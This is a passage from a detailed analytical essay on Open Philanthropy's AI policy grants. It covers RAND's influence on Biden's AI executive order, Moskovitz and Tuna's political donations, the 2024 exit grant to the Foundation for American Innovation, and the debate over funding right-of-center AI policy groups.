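There is better evidence that RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, affected government policy. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was CSET's founding director and had discretion over both of the 2023 grants, $5.5 million for AI risks in April and $10 million for biosecurity in May.

Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the White House alongside Matheny, was by then promoting a detailed plan to license advanced AI. In an email on April 19, he said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico he did so because the plan wasn't final. In September he testified about AI threats to a Senate subcommittee, and Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said the testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

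Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. That December, Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that Bordelon had traced RAND's influence on the order, and that RAND faced a wave of internal concern. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's (2024) later summary of his reporting, Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4.

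RAND described its role more modestly, saying it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions instead of helping the administration carry out its own ideas. Liberty Nation, a conservative outlet, repeated the remark. The Washington Examiner reports that Matheny had told an internal meeting in October that RAND's work had informed "a key executive action" due the next week.

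All this is good evidence that the administration adopted proposals from RAND, though comparing RAND's drafts with the final order would make the case stronger. The administration took only part of what Alstott had proposed that year, since the order required AI companies to submit reports but not to obtain licenses.

It is harder to show that Open Philanthropy's money changed RAND's advice. Alstott was circulating his licensing plan the same month as the first grant, so he very likely held this view before the money could affect it. RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its findings. The grants may still have mattered by giving people with those views more staff and time, and Open Philanthropy had known Matheny well enough since 2019 to anticipate how he would use the money.

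### From tech billionaires to a left-wing billionaire

The main critics in Politico's coverage, such as Raji and Venkatasubramanian, wanted Congress to do more about bias and privacy. They objected to Open Philanthropy as a tech-funded group with the wrong priorities. Conservative outlets repeated most of Bordelon's facts but interpreted them in partisan terms.

The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy a "left-wing billionaire-backed philanthropic organization". It added to Politico's findings by reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna had given overwhelmingly to Democrats and that their foundations supported left-wing causes. It also reported that two Republican senators had Horizon fellows, which fits poorly with its left-wing framing. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* repeated Raji's warning that licensing would entrench large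 companies, an argument that suits free-market readers as well as progressives. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) instead wrote of Silicon Valley billionaires "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" was an exaggeration, since Open Philanthropy published its grants and Horizon listed its fellows.

In July 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent his letters about AI staff paid by outside organizations, as part of an inquiry into who had worked on Biden's order. His letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, cites Bordelon's October article. The others went to the Federal Trade Commission and the departments of Commerce and Transportation, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024).

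On September 13 Cruz wrote to Matheny, asking RAND to explain its role in the order and to name everyone who had worked on it and anyone at RAND whose work another organization had paid for since January 2021. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and Horizon, and claimed that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony.

Those points were about documents anyone could check, but Cruz went well beyond them. He presented the order as a continuation of what he called the Biden administration's censorship of social media, and attacked its "woke AI 'safety' standards". He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

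The network faced this attack even though Horizon had fellows in Republican offices. Cruz's committee, then under Democratic control, had hosted a Horizon fellow and later hired that person full-time.

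## Democratic donors and the exit from a conservative grantee, 2024

In 2023, conservative outlets called Open Philanthropy left-wing, a label that fits its main donors' personal spending on elections. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given heavily to Democrats since 2016, and only one Democratic donor gave more than Moskovitz in the 2024 cycle. In July 2024, four months before the election, Open Philanthropy made an exit grant to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center group it had first funded in June 2023.

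The couple may have dropped FAI because of its conservative politics, but they had already been major Democratic donors for almost seven years when Good Ventures first paid the group.

### The couple's election giving

Moskovitz and Tuna donate to campaigns and political action committees (PACs) in their own names, not through Good Ventures. Campaigns and PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, and most published totals come from those reports.

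Moskovitz and Tuna had given only about $10,000 to federal candidates before September 2016, when they pledged $20 million to groups trying to defeat Donald Trump and other Republicans. Fortune (2016) reported that the pledge would make Moskovitz the third-largest donor of that election cycle. In *Compelled to Act*, the essay announcing the pledge, Moskovitz wrote that he and Tuna had always voted for the Democratic nominee but saw themselves as independent thinkers, and that they had reservations about anyone using large sums to influence elections. But he accused the Republican Party as a whole of "running on a zero-sum vision".

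They gave more than they had pledged. InfluenceWatch, using FEC records, counts $18,478,200 from Moskovitz and $7,880,900 from Tuna in 2016, a total of about $26.4 million. Moskovitz gave $6 million of his share to Priorities USA, which supported Hillary Clinton, and both spouses gave millions to the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that backs Democrats.

Their giving fell in the 2018 midterms, for which Inside Philanthropy's *These Billionaire Philanthropists Also Spent Big to Influence This Year's Mid-Term Election* (2018) reported $6.3 million for Democrats. It rose again in 2020. Inside Philanthropy's *Nine Wealthy Donors Who Were Major Players in the Most Expensive Election* (2020) reported that the couple spent about as much in the last few months of that campaign as in the whole 2016 cycle, just over $24 million. Most of the 2020 money went to Future Forward, a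 PAC that supported Joe Biden.

An analysis by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, put Moskovitz's 2024 donations at $51 million. Meyers, in *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*, reported that this made him the second-largest donor to Democrats, behind Michael Bloomberg. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk tops list of 2024 donors as worries grow* cites the same ranking but gives the figure as $52 million.

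| Election cycle | Reported giving | Donor | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $26.4 million | Both | FEC records |
| 2018 | $6.3 million | Both | Count before the final reports |
| 2020 | About $24 million | Both | Only the last few months of the campaign |
| 2022 | No separate figure | – | – |
| 2024 | $51 million | Moskovitz | OpenSecrets total for the cycle |

The 2020 figure is too low for the full cycle. One later press account put Moskovitz's spending to elect Biden at more than $50 million. *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) puts his donations to Democrats at more than $55 million between 2020 and September 20, 2024. That total includes the 2022 cycle but overlaps with the 2020 and 2024 figures, so adding it to them would count some donations twice. It leaves out money given through companies and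 through nonprofits that do not name their donors.

The party split is much clearer than the totals. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* notes that OpenSecrets classed only two of that cycle's ten largest donors, Bloomberg and Moskovitz, as "solidly Democratic/liberal". Among the recipients LittleSis lists, Future Forward received the most from Moskovitz, at $46.9 million across all cycles. The couple's other large recipients named by LittleSis and InfluenceWatch are Democratic committees or progressive groups.

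In February 2024 Moskovitz met Biden in San Francisco, reportedly to discuss AI safety, and soon afterward he and his wife gave at least $929,000 to Biden's campaign. A Republican who already distrusted Open Philanthropy would have found it hard to treat his politics and his philanthropy as unrelated, although the meeting doesn't show that he gave the money in return for a policy.

Open Philanthropy's grants had not simply followed the couple's political donations. In criminal justice, Tuna gave more than $2.25 million to Real Justice PAC, which helps elect progressive prosecutors, while Open Philanthropy was funding Pat Nolan's project at the American Conservative Union's foundation. The funding for Nolan's project began four months before the couple's pledge against Trump and continued during his first term. The couple's support for Democrats alone therefore can't explain why the funding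 for FAI stopped in 2024, and something else probably changed that year.

### Good Ventures cuts back

Good Ventures decided to narrow the range of causes it funds. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the decision on a discussion site for effective altruists, and EA Forum's *Good Ventures* dates his post to June 14, 2024. Good Ventures' own announcement said it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would also stop expanding into new causes in the near term.

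Good Ventures said rapid growth had "stretched us too thin" because each new cause took up its leaders' time. It wanted to concentrate on work those leaders felt more committed to. It had already told the affected grantees, and it said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It took sole responsibility for the decision, saying Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. It hoped other donors would take over some of the work.

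Good Ventures could have ended all funding for conservative AI policy groups such as FAI without exceeding the 5% limit or visibly changing the percentages it announced. Five percent of its 2023 grants was about $29 million, while FAI's first grant was roughly 0.1% of that year's total.

The announcement did not name the sub-causes. Berger gave only one example of work that Good Ventures did not plan to fund, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Participants in the discussion added others they had heard about, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp. One wrote that some of the affected areas were "on the AI side", without saying which. Neither the announcement nor Berger named right-of-center AI policy as an affected area.

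That silence is weak evidence either way. The later claim that Good Ventures had barred right-leaning work is based on other evidence, including an October 2025 update that listed right-of-center AI policy as an area where it would now consider more grants.

Berger described a change that could have hurt conservative groups even without a ban. Staff would set a higher bar for grants likely to take up Good Ventures' limited time. A grant to a conservative policy group could easily do so, since Moskovitz and Tuna might have to explain to Democratic allies why they were paying for it. A staff member choosing between two equally promising applicants would then have had a reason to pick the one less likely to need defending.

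Participants in the discussion disagreed about how much this would restrict Open Philanthropy's staff. Oliver Habryka, whose organization Lightcone Infrastructure runs the forum LessWrong and had lost some Open Philanthropy funding, argued that staff could no longer recommend a substantial share of the grants they considered most valuable. Berger agreed that the share was "non-trivial" but said that whether the change was huge was a matter of judgment. Moskovitz replied that the problem was inseparable from the lack of other donors, because staff had nobody else to send those grants to.

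### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics at length in the same discussion. His account no longer shows his name, but other participants addressed him by name and quoted the comments as his. He mainly complained that giving money away also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he considered scarcer than money. He said he spent some energy on nearly every cause he funded and found this harder when he lacked conviction.

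Insect welfare was one of his examples. He thought he might eventually accept the case for funding it ahead of work on chickens, cows or pigs, but after long thought he still had not. The grants were small, but there were more and more such areas. He wrote that he had deferred to others for years "until it became too much".

Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money supported, including what grantees did later. He and Tuna had become unpopular in San Francisco over their connection to Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz said he had not voted for Boudin. The connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Boudin. A public statement explaining this had helped only a little.

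One participant suggested giving a large sum to an independent organization that would choose grantees itself, so that Good Ventures could disclaim responsibility for the choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept the distinction, and he had come to agree. He did not want to discover again that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. He did not name the person or mention their party.

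If Moskovitz felt the same way about policy groups, he would have been especially uncomfortable funding a conservative think tank. Open Philanthropy restricted its grant to FAI to AI safety work, but FAI could still argue for other policies. The Boudin case shows that Moskovitz expected to be blamed for a grantee's other work.

Several participants summarized all this as "PR risk". Habryka had written that Moskovitz's strong opinions concerned his public reputation, or work that was "weird" in ways that might create other burdens. Moskovitz partly encouraged this label by agreeing, but then withdrew his agreement because readers had ignored the second half. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He accepted that reputation mattered, but said the burdens also included stress and the effort of defending decisions.

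He discussed his election giving in any detail only once, when he described "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work". He called that work a "stressful side hustle" and said he had hoped it would not recur. He gave the anxiety as an example of a burden he accepted because he believed in the work, in contrast to insect welfare, where he had less conviction. The remark is therefore not good evidence that the anxiety led him to drop conservative grantees, and fear of a Republican government would also have been a reason to keep friends on the right. The election may still have mattered indirectly, by leaving him less energy for grants he felt unsure about.

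Moskovitz wrote that an earlier attempt to remove individual problems with "a scalpel" had failed because he could not predict a grant's results well enough from his impression of it when it was made. He also said he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave the choice to its staff, and defended using "broad strokes". Under such a policy, a group such as FAI could lose its funding because of its category, even if nobody had objected to anything it did.

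However, he refused to go through specific decisions because he thought each new detail would give critics something else to attack. He did discuss some examples, such as insects, digital minds and Boudin, but none of them was a conservative policy group. His comments make it plausible that a group was excluded for political reasons, but they do not confirm it.

### The last grant to FAI

The exit grant was for $423,500, about three quarters the size of the first grant, and brought FAI's total to $976,000. Good Ventures dates it to July 2024. Open Philanthropy described the purpose of both grants in the same terms, but added that the exit grant would provide "operational support". The grant page gives no reason for the exit.

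The form of the grant is weak evidence of the motive, because Open Philanthropy also used exit grants in fields with no partisan dispute. It recommended a $582,000 exit grant to FABRIC, which worked to build the field of catastrophic risk, to cover about a year of operations. Another, of $69,900, went to Crate Free USA for its campaigns against confining pregnant pigs in narrow crates. An exit grant does suggest that the funder wanted to spare the group a sudden loss of funding.

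The dates fit the idea that FAI fell within one of the sub-causes Good Ventures was leaving. Good Ventures said in mid-June that it had already told the affected grantees, and FAI received its last grant within about six weeks. But the dates also fit a routine renewal decision, which Open Philanthropy would have had to make in the summer of 2024 anyway if the June 2023 grant was meant to last about a year.

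Nothing on the grant page suggests that Open Philanthropy's staff had changed their view of FAI's work. They might still have decided that it was no longer the best use of the money. Samuel Hammond's testimony to Congress had stressed the danger of adopting AI too slowly, and Open Philanthropy could reasonably have wanted a grantee more narrowly focused on safety.

FAI had its own reasons to distance itself from Open Philanthropy. Its executive director had publicly criticized effective altruists, and a group seeking Republican readers gained little from a connection to one of the largest Democratic donors. But FAI accepted another $423,500, so it does not seem to have been in a hurry to end the relationship.

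The timing suggests that neither Ted Cruz's inquiry nor Trump's victory caused the exit. Cruz opened his inquiry in the same month as the exit grant, but Open Philanthropy's grant investigations usually take long enough that the decision on FAI was probably well under way by then. Trump won four months after Open Philanthropy made the grant.

The most likely explanation is that Good Ventures decided to avoid groups like FAI. The main reason to think so is that it explains both the timing and the later renewed openness to right-leaning groups, though the dates alone would not justify much confidence. Whatever the motive, Open Philanthropy gave up its direct tie to a conservative AI policy group six months before Republicans took control of the White House and Congress.

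### Money for a new advocacy group

Open Philanthropy still funded other AI advocacy. By early December 2024, its website listed a grant of $3 million over two years to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Open Philanthropy described as a nonprofit advocacy organization focused on AI. The entry gives no award date. The grant was for general support, so ARI could spend it on any part of its work.

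Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, led ARI. His career alone is not enough to class the group as left-of-center.

Open Philanthropy also listed $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), which promotes AI-related issues, policy research and educational programs. The recipient and description differ from those of the ARI grant, although the amount and length are the same. The similar names suggest that the two groups are related, and US advocates often pair an organization that lobbies with a charity that does research and education. Open Philanthropy probably recommended two separate grants, worth $6 million together, rather than listing one grant twice.

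| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAI, first grant | $552,500 | June 2023 | AI safety research and advocacy |
| FAI, exit grant | $423,500 | July 2024 | The same, as operational support |
| ARI | $3,000,000 | Two years | General support |
| CRI | $3,000,000 | Two years | General support |

ARI's grant alone was about three times as large as everything FAI had received, but this does not mean that Open Philanthropy moved FAI's money to ARI. Without an award date, it isn't clear which decision came first, and Open Philanthropy could have afforded to fund both. The entries for ARI and CRI also don't identify the donor, so they show what staff were willing to recommend but not necessarily what Good Ventures preferred.

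The grants make it unlikely that FAI lost its funding because Open Philanthropy had become wary of advocacy again, as it had been in 2020. Open Philanthropy was now willing to give an advocacy group $3 million with few restrictions. ARI could also take its proposals to Republican offices, but it was less able than FAI to present them as coming from the right.

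## The dispute over funding for the political right, 2024–2025

After Good Ventures narrowed its giving in June 2024, people in AI safety argued online about whether Open Philanthropy would fund anything on the American right. The main critic was again Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team recommended grants on AI governance and policy, responded to such criticism after the November election.

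Neither man wanted AI policy to belong to one party, and Muehlhauser eventually confirmed that Good Ventures had declined to fund some right-of-center work. They disagreed about how much it had turned down, and about whether the right was such a small part of the field because the donor was reluctant or because there were too few good applicants.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka wrote that, from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He blamed Dustin Moskovitz more than the staff, many of whom he thought would gladly fund more groups on the right. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

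1. Good Ventures supplies most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs, and other donors cannot easily replace it.
2. Moskovitz is active in the Democratic Party and doesn't want a connection to anything "right-coded", meaning anything people associate with the right.
3. Policy groups that depend on Good Ventures foresee that working with the right could cost them all their funding.
4. They therefore steer away from Republicans, and AI policy becomes more polarized.

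He warned readers that part of this was speculation about how other people managed their reputations, and people who do that have reasons to hide it. He was "quite confident of the broad trends" but thought he was more likely to be wrong here than on subjects with plainer evidence.

The first premise is roughly right, though Habryka probably overstated it. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. Habryka offered to bet on the overall figure but conceded that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance, where he knew less about the funding. In 2025, other donors supplied about a fifth of the money that the organization directed across all causes. Even if Good Ventures' share were 80%, most grantees would still depend on one foundation.

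Muehlhauser's later statement supports part of the second premise, but not the motive. Moskovitz's own explanation was mostly about energy and conviction. One participant thought a donor could reasonably refuse to fund ideas he considers bad, but that refusing harmless ones to keep influence among Democrats seemed "a lot dodgier". The motive also matters to grantees, because a group can avoid particular positions a donor dislikes, but a donor worried about his standing with Democrats may object to whom the group associates with.

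The third premise is the weakest. When pressed, Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan groups. He thought there was a decent chance that the Horizon fellowship's funding would be in danger if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the program. He didn't expect the same trouble if the former fellow were a prominent Democrat. But Horizon had already placed fellows with Republican senators, and Muehlhauser named it as an example of work that Good Ventures was happy to fund.

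Horizon evidently kept its funding despite its contact with Republicans. Other groups may still have been cautious, since nobody had told them where the limits were. They could have seen the Foundation for American Innovation's (FAI's) loss of funding as a warning, whatever the reason for it. In a later podcast, Habryka added that a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

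Some readers rejected the whole argument. The leader of another organization replied only, "This is false." Someone else cited Open Philanthropy's support for Civita, a think tank that discusses foreign aid with conservative lawmakers in Norway, but Habryka reasonably dismissed this example as irrelevant to US politics. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to the American Conservative Union's prison reform project and the libertarian Niskanen Center were better counterexamples. They show that it had not always avoided the right, but the last of them dates from 2021, before the change Habryka was describing.

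Another commenter, who disagreed with Habryka on much else, thought that even many of Open Philanthropy's "bipartisan" grantees leaned left. He suggested asking what percentage of staff is Republican as a quick test for any new bipartisan initiative. He called this only a heuristic, because a 90% Democratic staff can sometimes do real bipartisan work. In other cases, he wrote, such a staff has few Republican contacts and only a cursory understanding of what Republicans think.

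The test is useful for deciding which groups to look at more closely, but not for classifying them. Outsiders also rarely have the information it requires, because think tanks do not publish their employees' party registration.

In a later discussion, one participant defended concentrating on Democrats before the 2024 election. He argued that opponents of regulation had more money to win over Donald Trump, so safety advocates would have had no influence on his administration anyway. That argument may be reasonable for the White House, but it is weaker for Congress, where Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Todd Young were already working on AI bills in 2023.

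### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser wrote that reducing catastrophic AI risk through public policy was "not an inherently liberal or conservative goal". He said that almost all the US work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan and dealt with policymakers in both parties. But he added that most people in AI policy, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, were personally left-of-center and had more contacts on that side. He therefore considered AI policy work that engages conservatives "especially urgent and neglected", and his team regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities to several funders.

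A reader noticed that he did not say whether Good Ventures was one of those funders. The reader did not blame a donor for refusing work that conflicted with its values, but thought a donor this important should be open about it because people plan careers around its decisions. Someone who cares about conservative AI policy, for example, might do more good by earning money to give away than by starting a group that the main funder will not support.

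Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had said "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He described the boundaries as fuzzy and far from Habryka's "even slightly right of center". He also thought they might change, and they did in October 2025.

Habryka complained that most people would have read the original statement to mean that Good Ventures had no substantial objection to right-of-center grants. He had a point, because even if the statement was accurate, it left out what a conservative applicant most needed to know.

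In his defense, Muehlhauser pointed to the more than 20 other donors that Open Philanthropy regularly advised on catastrophic risks. Over the previous year, it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups in the field, including some that Good Ventures had recently dropped. These donors made their own decisions and declined most recommendations, but a recommended group often received funding from one or more of them. He added that Good Ventures was among the most flexible of the AI funders his team advised, so the other donors had restrictions too.

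He also denied that money was the bottleneck. His team had looked for right-of-center opportunities for years and found only a few that met its standard, although "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars were available for such work. He encouraged anyone who wanted to start or expand a right-of-center group to apply, and said the closure of Good Ventures should not change people's plans much.

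Open Philanthropy judged groups by their expected impact on catastrophic risk from AI. A conservative group with excellent access to Republicans might still fall short if it mainly wanted the government to adopt AI faster. The shortage was therefore of groups that were both right-of-center and focused on catastrophic risk, a much smaller category than conservatives with views on AI.

### Whether a closed funder reduces the supply of founders

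Habryka answered that the two shortages were connected, because fewer people would start right-of-center groups if the largest donor refused to fund them and the other donors rejected most of what staff sent them. He also thought that Muehlhauser's team did not know most of the people who could do good work on the right, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

Both men could be right. If a conservative founder has to rely on three outside donors, and each independently accepts 30% of the proposals it sees, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Most recommended groups would then get money even though each donor declines most recommendations, much as Muehlhauser described.

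The founder also needs the first grant to be renewed. If the odds are the same the second time, the chance of getting both grants is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 43%. The odds would be worse if donors had similar tastes, because one refusal would make the next more likely. A founder whom Good Ventures was willing to support would face much less uncertainty, since almost every conditionally approved grant was eventually funded. The acceptance rates in this example are invented, but the difference in uncertainty could easily decide whether someone leaves a secure job on Capitol Hill.

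The history is less favorable to Habryka, because the shortage began before Good Ventures' refusal. By 2020, Open Philanthropy had not funded any conservative think tank's AI work, although Good Ventures had not yet announced any retreat. In 2023 Good Ventures was willing to fund FAI, but no wave of similar groups followed in the year before the donor's exit.

The growth of the Niskanen Center's immigration program, however, suggests that funding can create a supply of grantees. Open Philanthropy never made a comparable long-term commitment to a right-of-center AI group, so nobody knows how many founders such a commitment would have attracted.

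Habryka pointed out that staff would consider whether any donor was likely to pay before evaluating a grant, so they could also have undercounted the good opportunities. He knew of one or two right-of-center projects that had eventually found funding, and said Open Philanthropy's involvement had been "slightly anti-helpful". Muehlhauser guessed that his team had judged those projects weak, and asked Habryka to send promising people to its open call for proposals.

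Most likely, Good Ventures' refusal prolonged a shortage it had not caused. It is impossible to say by how much, because people who decide against starting a group leave no record of that decision.

### Published grants by political class

Published grant totals show the balance better than either man's impressions. The table below covers grants of known amounts to US policy groups through the end of 2024. It excludes foreign and international groups, AI companies, and individual academics.

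| Recipient | Political class | Published total |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Nonpartisan | $101,920,000 |
| RAND, without its biosecurity grant | Nonpartisan | $13,000,000 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nonpartisan | $11,800,000 |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Nonpartisan | $5,391,679 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Nonpartisan | $3,000,000 |
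| Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) | Nonpartisan | $3,000,000 |
| Vista Institute for AI Policy | Nonpartisan | $846,265 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Nonpartisan | $828,049 |
| Wilson Center | Nonpartisan | $691,214 |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Nonpartisan | $597,717 |
| WestExec | Nonpartisan | $540,000 |
| **All nonpartisan recipients** | | **$141,614,924** |
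| FAI | Right-of-center | $976,000 |
| Self-described conservative, libertarian or progressive groups | – | None |

FAI's two grants come to about 0.7% of the total. CSET accounts for most of the rest, and without it FAI's share rises to 2.4%.

RAND's total combines the $5.5 million grant for AI risks with two Open Philanthropy gifts that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend as he chose. One was $5 million for several initiatives. The other was $2.5 million, which Open Philanthropy said Matheny put toward a technology policy training program and a research fund. Some of this money probably paid for work on technologies other than AI. Horizon's figure comes from Good Ventures' tax filings and includes funding for fellows who worked on biosecurity.

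The CNAS total uses the updated amount in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* and adds three small grants. It omits the $8.3 million renewal, which may have come after 2024. The smaller think tank grants appear in Longterm Wiki, a public database of grant records. Its *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* describes a research project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan, and its *Wilson Center* describes a two-year seminar series for policymakers in Washington. Longterm Wiki also records a $291,214 grant to the Wilson Center to pilot a training program.

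Open Philanthropy's descriptions give no award dates for the Vista grant to build up the field of AI law, the award to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, or the two RAND gifts. If all four awards came after 2024, FAI's share would still round to 0.7%. Including Open Philanthropy's pre-2021 grants to institutions such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies would make FAI's share smaller.

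No AI policy grant in the table went to a group that calls itself progressive or libertarian. The closest are two 2016 grants, one for Robin Hanson's research and one to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonpartisan digital civil liberties group.

The table therefore gives no sign that Open Philanthropy favored progressive groups over conservative ones. Over 99% of the money went to groups with no declared politics. One could argue that ARI and CRI belong on the left because a former Democratic congressman leads ARI. That would put $6 million on the left, about six times FAI's total, but about 95% of the money would still have gone to groups with no declared politics.

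Whether this funding was balanced depends on who works at the nonpartisan groups and who listens to them. Muehlhauser's description of the field implies that many of their employees are Democrats. Some of the groups, such as CNAS and CSET, clearly had access to Republicans. But if a Republican office would trust advice only from its own side, Open Philanthropy had funded just one group that could provide it.

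Unpublished grants could change these figures. Open Philanthropy left a few sensitive grants out of its database, and these may have gone disproportionately to conservative groups, which have more reason than most to fear a public link to a major Democratic donor. The grants that Muehlhauser's team referred to other donors are even harder to trace, since those donors don't have to disclose them.

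However, only a large amount of hidden money would change the right's share much. If other donors had quietly given right-of-center AI groups $5 million on Open Philanthropy's advice, that share would rise to about 4%. It would be lower if those donors also gave to nonpartisan groups, which is very likely.

### A language model checks the 2024 grants

As a quicker check, Habryka gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model, a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024. He asked whether any of them might have gone to a right-of-center think tank or political organization in the United States, and the model found none.

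Another participant asked what Habryka would find if he searched for left-of-center groups in the same way. The model picked out 11 of 151 grants, worth $6.4 million, or about 4% of the money. Its odd choices included a trade association for plant-based food, two groups that want more housing built, and a study tour of health projects in Ghana. The participant objected that support for new housing is not clearly left- or right-wing. Habryka also thought the answer was poor and said the model had missed AI grants he considered left-leaning.

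The model's search did not find FAI's exit grant, a clear counterexample to the claim that Open Philanthropy had funded no right-of-center policy group in 2024. The model may have missed the grant because the spreadsheet did not include it yet. The grant dates from July, and every grant the model listed dates from between January and June.

Finding the grant would have done little to settle the argument, because a final payment to a group is weak evidence that the funder is still willing to support it. Habryka himself said that less than a year had passed since Good Ventures changed course, too short a time to expect many counterexamples even if he was wrong.

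### Whether other donors replaced FAI's money

FAI is the only case in which outsiders can check Muehlhauser's claim that other donors would step in. FAI's most visible replacement donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives to AI safety through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's evaluators estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator's judgment. This system favors groups that at least one evaluator is excited about over groups that all of them find acceptable, which helps applicants that divide opinion.

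The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $189,000 for FAI in the second half of 2023, while Open Philanthropy was still supporting it. After Open Philanthropy's exit, the fund recommended $518,000, more than the exit grant (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In 2025 it recommended $777,000 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

| Round | Recommended for FAI | Recommended for all groups | FAI's share |
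|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $189,000 | $9.16 million | 2.1% |
| Second half of 2024 | $518,000 | $19.01 million | 2.7% |
| 2025 | $777,000 | $34.33 million | 2.3% |

The two rounds after the exit total $1,295,000, about a third more than Open Philanthropy had given FAI in total. Open Philanthropy had restricted its grants to AI safety work, while Tallinn's were for general support. FAI could have spent some of Tallinn's money on other subjects, so his grants do not prove that its AI safety work stayed the same size.

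The amounts also don't show that Tallinn was trying to make up for Open Philanthropy's exit. He was already a donor, and FAI's share of each round changed little while the rounds grew quickly. FAI may have been lucky that the fund was expanding just as Open Philanthropy left.

The Hewlett Foundation, the other donor with a public grant that summer, was not a substitute because its June 2024 grant of $165,000 to FAI was for a podcast called *The Realignment*.

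FAI's results also bear on the claim that good opportunities were scarcer than money. Its 2024 award was the 11th largest of about 80 in that round, slightly more than the $513,500 for Habryka's Lightcone, and no evaluator publicly objected to it. People who cared about catastrophic AI risk evidently still thought a right-of-center group was worth funding after Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it.

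The evaluators also thought FAI could use somewhat more money, but that many other groups had a stronger claim to it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimates how they would have spent a larger budget. It lists nothing more for FAI if the budget grew by $5 million. If the budget grew by $10 million, it lists an additional $180,000 for FAI, a little less than the cost of one fellow in Horizon's first cohort.

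Tallinn would have been harder for a new group to rely on. The fund's largest recommendation in 2024 was $1.62 million, for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm. Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years for ARI. To match that, a conservative start-up would have needed close to $1.62 million from the fund two years in a row.

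## Funded groups under Republican deregulation, 2025

In January 2025 Republicans took over the White House and the Senate and kept the House, six months after Open Philanthropy's last grant to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). The policy groups Open Philanthropy still funded were mostly nonpartisan and now had to interest an administration that wanted fewer rules for AI companies. In July the administration published an AI plan with several security measures those groups had requested. The same month, the administration lost a fight in Congress over state AI laws, largely because other conservatives turned against it.

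### What Republicans changed

Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, the day he took office. Three days later he signed his own order, which called for a national AI plan. In February NITRD, a federal research office, asked the public for ideas for the plan in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.

In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office had tested advanced models under Biden. Its survival had been in doubt until about June, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Researchers React*.

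The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July. It contains more than 90 federal actions, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Money in Politics Roundup*. Many would speed up AI development, make data centers easier to build, or promote American AI abroad.

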